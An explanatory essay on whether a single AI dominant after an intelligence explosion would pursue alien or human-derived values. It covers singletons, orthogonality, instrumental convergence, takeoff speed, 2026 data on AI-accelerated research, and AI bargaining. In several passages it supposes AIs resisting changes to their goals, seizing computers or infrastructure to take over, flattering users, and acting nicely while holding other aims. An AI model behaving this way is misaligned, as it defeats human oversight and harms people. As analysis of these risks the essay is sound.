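# Alien or Human Values After an Intelligence Explosion: What a Single Dominant AI Would Pursue

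## The question and the ideas behind it

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that its abilities quickly rise far beyond the human level. Some writers expect that the first system to emerge from this process could take control of the world and keep it. That system would then get whatever it wanted on Earth, and perhaps everywhere its machines could reach. What would it want? Some people expect alien goals, unrelated to anything people care about, and their usual example is an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Others expect goals that descend from human values, because people build these systems and train them on human writing. But even a goal that starts from something as ordinary as the wish for happiness can lead to a universe that hardly anyone alive would choose.

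### The intelligence explosion and its speed

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the British mathematician Irving John Good (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

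Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good was optimistic about the project, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also thought that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

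The weak step is the one from "could design better machines" to "explosion". Whether an explosion follows depends on how hard each round of improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose the first redesign takes six months. If every later redesign takes half as long as its predecessor, the total of 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months stays within a year, however many redesigns there are. If every redesign takes six months, ten of them take five years. If each round is much harder than the last, progress becomes very slow even with machines doing the work. Good gave a reason to expect machines to take over the designing, but little reason to expect one of these outcomes over the others.

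People who write about AI call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce 2012) uses "hard" and "soft" for much the same contrast. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) gives the usual definition of superintelligence: an intellect far better than the most able people at almost everything, including original science, good judgement and social skills. A chess computer does not qualify because it is clever in only one domain. The scientific community does not qualify either, because you cannot hold a conversation with it and its members are too loosely connected to count as one intellect.

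Bostrom thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might be very short, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". A superintelligence could build better hardware for itself and improve its own source code, and anyone with spare computers could copy it at almost no cost. He also thought that reaching human-level AI looked much harder than this later step. This was his judgement in 2003, not an established result. The speed matters because a slow takeoff would give people years to notice and correct what a system is pursuing, and would give rivals years to catch up. In a fast takeoff, the values the system happens to start with may determine the outcome.

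### One agency at the top

A fast takeoff might leave every rival permanently behind, although many people doubt that it would. Bostrom calls such an outcome a "singleton". He was already using the word on a mailing list in 1998, when he said he was still looking for a really good definition (Bostrom, 1998). *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which a philosophy journal printed in 2006, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Writers often use the word for the agency itself.

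The definition is broad. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A world government would not be one if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. A singleton does not need to be a single mind or to interfere much in people's lives. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security. Its inhabitants still disagree among themselves and hardly ever notice it.

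A singleton can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many powers fails to solve, but nothing outside it can correct it. A badly run state has neighbours that overtake it, take in its emigrants or set an example to its reformers. As Bostrom puts it, "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." The values of one AI could therefore matter much more than those of any government so far. The concept leaves those values open. Bostrom remarked in his 1998 message that a singleton is a matter of global efficiency, and that the hypothesis does not specify what the efficiency is for.

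### What intelligence does and does not imply about goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because of what it leads to. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives filling out a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Few people enjoy it, but skipping it brings trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want. Questions about an AI's values are questions about its final goals.

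Bostrom's paper is the standard source for two claims about such goals. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Muehlhauser (2012) uses a similar definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under the thesis, a superintelligence could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, as its only fundamental goal. It could be brilliant at physics and logistics and use those abilities entirely for counting sand.

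An artificial mind could be stranger than an extraterrestrial. Bostrom points out that an extraterrestrial would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, and a social species might resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things at all.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If that is right, an AI could learn every fact and still want only to count grains of sand. But the thesis could also hold without Hume's view if, for example, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs might incline it to do.

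Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine a particular goal. Nor does it show that alien goals are likely, only that we can't count on intelligence to bring benevolence. Bostrom makes a separate argument about likelihood, based on engineering. He thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values.

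He also listed three grounds on which people might still predict a superintelligence's behaviour. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it the goal they chose. It may have inherited its motives from a human, as a faithful computer emulation of someone's brain might, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. And even if nobody knows its final goal, people can ask which instrumental goals almost any agent would have.

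One answer to that last question is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. His best example is an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be completely certain that it has counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps checking. Each test is less useful to it than the one before, but if acquiring resources sacrifices nothing it cares about and it has no better use for them, it goes on acquiring them to run more tests.

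Bostrom adds that the case is weaker for agents that face equally powerful rivals or lack efficient ways of turning raw matter into something useful. A singleton with mature technology has neither problem, so it would have reason to send self-copying probes to other stars almost regardless of its final goal. An AI devoted to human welfare might expand through space as readily as one devoted to sand. Someone who saw an AI gathering power would therefore learn very little about whether its values were alien or human.

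### Where the paperclips and the utilitronium came from

The paperclip maximiser illustrates both theses. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, it is a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it resists any attempt to change that goal. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom attributes this outcome to a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing its goal system. An older version of *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars.

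It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip example. On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote to the Extropians mailing list about "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned it in passing and did not introduce it as a new idea. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that opened in Baden-Baden on 28 July that year, but he must have written it some time earlier, so the dates do not show who was first. The editors at LessWrong first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky's message.

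People disagree about what the paperclip example is meant to show, and this matters more than who came up with it first. Many readers think it describes an AI that somebody told to make paperclips, so that the fault lies in the instruction. According to the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. Researchers call a fault in the instruction a failure of outer alignment and a fault in what the system internalises a failure of inner alignment. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI's goal is some arrangement of molecules, and the arrangement that takes the fewest resources to make happens to be tiny and shaped like a paperclip. The forum's editors now prefer the term "squiggle maximiser", so that people don't think of actual paperclips.

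The history of utilitronium is less clear, including who coined the term. The word follows the pattern of "computronium", matter optimised for computing. When LessWrong (2010) opened an entry on it in June of that year, the first editor noted that the idea came up in comments on the site but was hard to find with a search engine, so the idea is older than the entry. Its meaning has also changed. Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* defines it as relatively uniform matter optimised for maximum utility of whatever kind, so a paperclip maximiser's utilitronium is paperclips. The entry adds that for more complex values, no uniform arrangement of matter would be best. A universe full of copies of one thing would therefore be a sign that whatever controlled it had simple values.

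In arguments about AI, the word usually has a narrower sense: matter and energy arranged to produce the most bliss per unit. A less ambiguous name for this is "hedonium", which EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman. Pearce uses "utilitronium" in the narrow sense in his 2012 paper. He argues that classical utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, seem committed to converting all accessible matter and energy into utilitronium, which would end intelligent life. Whether that is a reason to do it or to doubt the theory is a separate moral dispute. Even a superintelligence that accepted the theory would have to decide what to build. Pearce asks whether sublime experiences in minds the size of Jupiter would be better than the greatest possible number of specks of minor bliss, and he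 regards the question as very much open.

### Human in origin is not the same as acceptable

Where a goal's content comes from is a separate question from whether people would accept the result. Even if paperclips stand for alien values and bliss for human ones, the labels "alien" and "human" do not mean "bad" and "good". Values are alien if none of their content comes from what people care about, even when human actions caused an AI to have them. They are human-derived if their content comes from human concerns, whether or not anyone approves of where they lead. The fairest test of acceptance is probably what a wide range of people would say after reflection. Bostrom describes such reflection as how we would have judged an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time, deliberated carefully, and had more memory and better intelligence.

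Some cases in between show why both questions are needed. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, developers train an AI to treat smiling human faces as a sign that it is doing well. A powerful enough system could meet that standard by covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom warned that the people who develop a superintelligence might have it serve only a small group, such as its creators or whoever commissioned it. In the extreme case, the group is one person.

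| Case | Where the content comes from | Would people accept the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Alien: an arbitrary goal that nobody holds as an end | No |
| Arbitrary microscopic patterns | Alien: connected to no human concern | No |
| Smiling faces | Human-derived: a sign of happiness in place of happiness | No |
| Utilitronium | Human-derived: pleasure, with every other concern left out | Most would not; some utilitarians would |
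| One ruler's wishes | Human-derived: the concerns of a single person | The ruler would; most others would not |
| What people would want after reflection | Human-derived: the concerns of many people, thought through | Yes, as far as their conclusions agree |

The smiling faces, the utilitronium and the ruler's wishes are "disguised human values", meaning values that are human in origin but not accepted. "Distorted" is a plainer word, since each simplifies or exaggerates a human concern, or takes it from too few people. Their human origin can be very hard to recognise. A traveller who found a region of space full of uniform bliss, with no conversation, no music and nobody recognisable as a person, might well attribute it to an utterly alien mind, even though it grew out of something almost everyone cares about.

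The line between alien and human-derived goals is not sharp. Paperclips count as alien because Bostrom presents the goal as completely arbitrary. If a stationery firm had asked for them, they would stand in for the owner's wish for profit, much as the tiny smiles stand in for happiness. A critic could fairly object that nobody ever cared about microscopic smiles without faces, so they belong with the squiggles. Whether a goal counts as human depends on how much of the original concern has to survive in it. People who set that threshold differently may predict the same future but disagree about whether to call it alien or human, so some of their disagreement is only about labels.

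People's initial acceptance of a future may not show that it is good for them. Bostrom warns of a "false utopia", which people might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost. People could welcome such a future when it arrived, even if they would have rejected it after more thought. An AI with alien values might also behave acceptably for a while. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and for which promoting human welfare happens to be the best way to do so. People might be quite content with this machine until circumstances changed and destroying them would let it calculate more decimals.

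### How present AI systems get their goals

Bostrom's early papers mostly describe designers who choose a goal and build it in. Developers of present language models instead train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the network predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it written by humans. It assigns a probability to every candidate, and the training program calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero for a confident right guess and large for a confident wrong one. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Over trillions of pieces, the network learns grammar, facts, and how different sorts of people talk and argue. It can then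 continue a text in the voice of many different characters, which researchers call personas. The helpful assistant that users talk to is one of them. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or works through tasks, and its behaviour is scored by a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether its code passes tests. The training program adjusts the numbers again to make behaviour similar to what scored well more likely.

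Developers choose the training text and the scores, and whatever the model comes to pursue develops from both, since nobody writes a final goal into the system. Pre-training seems to be a way for human concerns to get in, a little like the inheritance that Bostrom discussed for brain emulations, although a system that can predict what people would write need not want what they want. Reinforcement learning can also reward a proxy, something that merely correlated with the intended goal in training. If raters tend to prefer answers that flatter them, flattery and helpfulness rise together in the scores, and a model may end up pursuing flattery. Flattery is at least recognisably human, but a quirk in the software that checks the tests could just as well become a proxy, and it would have almost nothing to do with human concerns.

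## Whether a fast takeoff would leave one agent in control

Several companies are building similar AI systems, and an intelligence explosion might improve all of these systems at about the same time. What a single dominant AI would want is a pressing question only if one system gets far ahead of the others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the fullest case that this could happen.

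Bostrom's argument has five steps. First, one project gets ahead of its rivals. Second, its lead grows because better AI does better AI research, so the leader improves fastest. Third, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination. Fourth, the project chooses to use this advantage, for instance by shutting down its rivals. Fifth, it keeps control for good, which makes it a singleton. You can reject any of these steps and still expect an intelligence explosion.

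Bostrom thought that whether one project ends up in control depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, but if it takes decades, many projects will probably go through it together. He thought a takeoff lasting months could lead to either outcome.

A leader might also decline to use its advantage. The writer Brian Tomasik points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that for several years after 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not destroy the Soviet Union. Bostrom answers that an AI may lack much of what holds governments back, such as internal quarrels and confusion about what would happen next. If people still control the AI, they decide whether to use the advantage, and the danger is that a few of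 them seize power. Tomasik suspects that a monopoly on superintelligence would be easier to keep than the nuclear one was, since AI allows much better surveillance, and that a country holding it might outcompete everyone else without a war.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose capability, measured on some scale, doubles every T months, and the leader is L months ahead of a rival on the same path. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the rival. If the doubling time is twelve months, a three-month lead makes the leader 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable, an advantage hardly anyone would call decisive. If the doubling time is one month, the same lead makes the leader 2^3, or 8, times as capable.

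An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead in capability into a large one. In a simple example, two developers are three months apart, and each doubles its AI's capability every twelve months until the AI can take over the research, then every month after that. By the time the rival reaches that point, the leader has doubled three more times and is 8 times as capable. The rival is still three months behind, but the capability gap is wider because the leader now makes far more progress in three months.

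| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a six-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.09 times |
| 6 months | 1.41 times | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2.83 times |
| Half a month | 64 times | 8 times |

The example assumes that both developers grow at the same rate once they reach the same stage, that no information leaks and that nobody shares anything. If the rival can double only every six weeks after its own research takes off, then three months into that phase it has grown 4-fold while the leader has grown 64-fold, so the advantage is 16 rather than 8. But if the rival can copy enough of the leader's work to halve the lead, the advantage falls from 8 to 2.83. Selling access to the leading AI might also reduce the advantage, because rivals could use it for their own research.

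The leader also needs to keep growing to stay ahead. If it runs out of improvements, the rival reaches the same ceiling three months later, so the leader would have to act before then.

It is also unclear what being 8 times as capable would let anyone do. A decisive advantage has to hold against everyone else combined, and a leader with 8 units of capability is weaker than ten rivals with one unit each who work together. The AI writer J. Storrs Hall made a similar argument, which Tomasik finds one of the more convincing ones against a sudden takeover. Hall argued that an AI that improved itself into a world superpower would have to outpace the whole world economy, and that it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most ambitious people do. A factor of 8 might therefore be far too small, but a factor of several thousand, which a three-month lead would give at a doubling time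 of one week, might be enough.

### Hanson's tool company

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the early steps of the argument in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later published the collected debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is their word for a very sudden takeoff.

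Hanson notes that tools often help people improve other tools. When these loops of improvement are short and the help is strong, a set of tools can improve quickly together, but such bursts usually run out. By his count, only three in human history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. He imagines a company called UberTool, which finds a promising set of tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly expand to dominate most industries. He asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

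The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team had shown a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He was right about what computers could do, years before most people. Yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a few more insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

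Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows when competitors buy inputs from each other, follow common standards or learn about each other's work. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

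Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also pointed out that many people can use a good design at once, whereas an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs from using them. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and saw no reason why AIs should gain more from past success than human teams with good tools.

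Developments since then have supported Yudkowsky more on this point. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers, but the engineers still did the thinking, and their number was limited. An AI that does research is both the tool and the researcher, and a company can run many copies of it, so the thousands of small insights could come from one company. Hanson's point about leaks doesn't depend on how many researchers a company has, and it has held up better.

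### Slow progress with one winner anyway

Tomasik once leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, but changed his mind in 2014 after a friend pointed out how much computing power a human-level mind would need. He came to expect a soft takeoff, in which AI transforms all of society through many small steps. One reason is that almost all AI innovations have been small, and even in human evolution no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. He also thinks that data matters more than a clever algorithm in a learning system, and that both depend on hardware, which grows steadily. Even a theoretically optimal algorithm for intelligence would need vast amounts of hardware or crude approximations to do anything useful.

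Some of this now looks dated. Algorithms have improved much faster than Tomasik's picture suggests, and the 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the steady growth in computing for the largest training runs at about 4.5 times a year. But his main claim is that abilities would grow in many small steps, which is compatible with rapid growth.

Tomasik also treats the speed of the takeoff and the number of winners as separate questions. Even without an intelligence explosion, a human-level AI might take over by spreading copies of itself across the internet and getting control of important infrastructure. A balance of power among many AIs might also be temporary. An agent that gains central authority is unlikely to lose it through an internal revolt because a computer, unlike a king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey. Tomasik argues that because competition is unstable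 and a singleton is stable, one faction will eventually conquer the rest or the factions will reach a lasting agreement. But a stable outcome may still take a very long time to reach, and he allows that an agreement among factions that still disagree could break down.

### Can anything that large stay united?

Wolf Tivy, an editor at Palladium, argues in the magazine's *God Hates Singletons* that lasting control is impossible. He says minds and states are united only while they act against outside resistance. A world ruler has to divide its work among parts, such as armies, industries and intelligence services, which have their own practical interests even if they all agree on ultimate values. Once no external enemy remains, the parts compete for power over each other and sometimes go to war. A very intelligent dictator wouldn't escape the problem, because it would either lose track of its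 subordinates or take so much of their conflict into its own mind that it stopped being coherent.

A ruling AI could also become divided because it doesn't know which strategy is best. Tivy imagines a superintelligence that has to choose between something like heavy industry and self-replicating nanotechnology. It may not be able to work out which is better by reasoning alone, so it has to build both and compare them, and the two then compete for space and resources.

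His examples are human institutions, whose members have separate interests from birth. Two copies of an AI that values all paperclips equally, no matter where they are or which copy makes them, have no such interests. Errors or random changes could eventually make their goals diverge. They may also disagree about facts, such as which factory design works better, but they could test the designs and would have little reason to go to war over them.

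Tivy supports his case with mathematics. Results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem seem to prevent any consistent system from fully modelling its own consequences, and MIRI spent years looking for an agent design that would provably keep its goals but didn't find one. However, these theorems limit what a system can prove, and many things are reliable without a proof. Löb's theorem even helps in one simple case. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the programs will find it if they search for long enough.

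Tivy's objection casts more doubt on permanent rule by one set of values than on a takeover. Even if he is right about the very long run, a singleton that splits into factions after a thousand years will have had that long to decide what happens to everyone else, and factions descended from one AI may all be equally indifferent to people.

### The evidence as of late 2026

The debate of 2008 relied mostly on historical analogies. There is now direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but most of it comes from one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main conclusion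 that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests largely on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers still use the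 models mainly as assistants.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects AI to be a substantial part of the reason a year brings two years' worth of progress. In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. METR had already argued in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had plausibly crossed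 the threshold by mid-July.

Doubling the pace of progress does not by itself make a lead decisive. If capability used to double every twelve months and now doubles every six, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.41 times as capable as a rival, up from 1.19 times. Whether progress keeps accelerating matters more.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it might continue very quickly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she asks how much AI must speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two thirds of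 the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of about 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, software progress depends on the square root of research labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to roughly 10 times because ideas get harder to find as progress continues, but she calls that estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of about 12 in informal polls. This adds little support to her estimate, because METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little effort, and making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company to the same degree.

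In the same model, an explosion driven by software requires a large increase in labour. If software and computing start out equal, doubling the pace of progress takes 9 times the labour, quadrupling it takes 49 times, and an eightfold pace takes 225 times. Hiring people could never supply this much labour, but AI perhaps could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once the research effort of AI systems matches that of humans, it would grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human effort. This estimate multiplies a tenfold annual gain in how efficiently AI runs by a 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power available to run it. At that rate, labour would rise from 9 to 225 times its starting level in a year, and the pace of progress would go from double to eight times the original. Capability that once doubled every twelve months would then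 double every six weeks, so a three-month lead would be worth a factor of 4, or less if ideas quickly become harder to find.

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but also describes some limits. The largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they hit constraints such as electricity, and algorithms might become 1,000 times as efficient. Together, these would give a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, or about fivefold a year, which is slower than the tenfold yearly rate at the time. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of them changed several times during the assessment and that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

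It is harder to say how far ahead any developer is. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may be speeding up more than its rivals, but METR also suggested that its earlier scores may have been too low, or that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Rankings of public models don't settle the matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who stresses that companies keep stronger models to themselves. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A rival that matches Anthropic's best public model could be several months behind, or it could have stronger unreleased models of its own.

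Hanson's leaks still matter, and the companies evidently agree. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. If a written report could help competitors that much, a good part of the lead must consist of knowledge that they could copy. The redactions also show that a company can try to keep such knowledge from leaking. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that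 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. A slower pace would work against a runaway lead by making each month of lead worth less, provided that the leader slowed down too.

A decisive advantage is still possible, but a factor of 4 over the nearest rival is far from world domination. A single winner seems to need either much faster doubling than anyone has measured or a lead that grows well beyond a few months.

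### If several agents share control

Several AIs of similar strength could still end up as one agent by making a deal. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants bliss, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of their usable resources. Fighting gives each an expected 40% of the original resources, while an even split gives each 50%, so both prefer the split. If their chances of winning are instead 80% and 20%, fighting gives them an expected 64% and 16%, and both still do better by splitting the resources in proportion to those chances.

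They could do better still if they value places differently. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care where its paperclips are, but an AI devoted to the people now alive may care far more about the Earth than about distant galaxies, so it could take the Earth and give up most of the rest.

The main obstacle to a deal between two AIs is trust, since either might break the deal later, as states break treaties when the balance of power shifts. The AIs might address this by inspecting each other's code, or by jointly building a successor that pursues both goals in agreed proportions and then handing power over to it. The successor would be the one agent in control, but its values would be a compromise that no developer chose. For example, it might fill half the reachable universe with bliss and half with paperclips, a mix of human-derived and alien values.

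Human concerns would count for everything or nothing if a single agent won, depending on its goals, whereas in a bargain among several agents, a weak one that cares about people may get enough for them. If the agents divided a billion stars, a 1% share would be ten million, far more than everyone now alive could need. But at least one agent with real bargaining power has to care about people, because people who control nothing the AIs need could not demand a share themselves.

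Several AIs are more likely than one to include an AI that cares about people, but only if their values differ. Suppose each of five AIs has a 30% chance of caring about people. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one cares is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If all five come from the same training methods and share the same flaws, it could be as low as 30%. When companies copy each other's techniques, they make a single winner less likely but also make their systems' values more alike.

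Without a bargain, competition would affect which values survive. After fifty years, an agent that reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year will have 13 times as much as one that started equal but grew 1.9-fold a year because it spent some of its resources on what it cares about. Tivy expects practicality to win out over values in this way. Competition need not favour alien values, though, because an AI devoted to human welfare could also reinvest everything for fifty years before spending. An AI that cares about people alive today would find that harder, since many of them would die while it waited.

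## The case for alien values

If one AI ends up in control, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect its goals to be alien. They made their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book for general readers with extensive online supplements. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 4*, that chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers what AIs will want and why training would not remove the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to want something that looks pointless to people, and to cause human extinction as a side effect of getting it. They don't expect developers to ask for anything evil or foolish, or the AI to resent what they ask.

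In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, yet if you examined their brains, you might be unable to tell which was whose. People who forget how small the cluster is tend to project human tastes onto other minds. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find a human woman attractive.

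A mind drawn at random from that space would almost certainly not share human values. But developers don't draw minds at random, so the argument also needs a reason why they would fail to give an AI human values. Bostrom's reason, that simple goals are easier to build than human-like ones, made sense for programmers who write a goal into a machine, but not for developers who train a neural network. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue from how training works.

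### Many motives behind one behaviour

One of the book's supplements, on why an AI might stray from its training target, gives the example of an AI trained to paint your barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks from you, or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would have a mixture of such preferences. All of them lead to a red barn, and the training scores depend only on the painting, so they can't distinguish an AI that cares about red barns from one that likes bright colours.

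Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that training tends to produce whichever of these motives is easiest to reach and improves the scores straight away. They compare this with the evolution of squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter, hunger and reproduction could store nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them could have had one. An urge to hide nuts was much easier for natural selection to produce, and it works well enough even though squirrels seem to lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide.

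Yudkowsky and Soares guess that current models are picking up similar urges, and they give flattery as an example. A model whose goal was to improve its users' lives would stop praising someone when the praise was feeding a delusion, but some models have continued. A model that plans ahead could have the same fault, since the training data may fit "do what helps" and "do what gets high ratings" equally well.

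What the AI does later depends on how its drives balance. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the friendliness of present chatbots as an equilibrium among many internal forces, which depends on how intelligent the AI is, what inputs it gets and what it is able to do. If those change, the forces may settle into a different balance. For example, a superintelligence that liked bright colours could make things far brighter than a painted barn. Nobody can infer the balance from good behaviour so far. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting nicely.

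### The analogy with evolution

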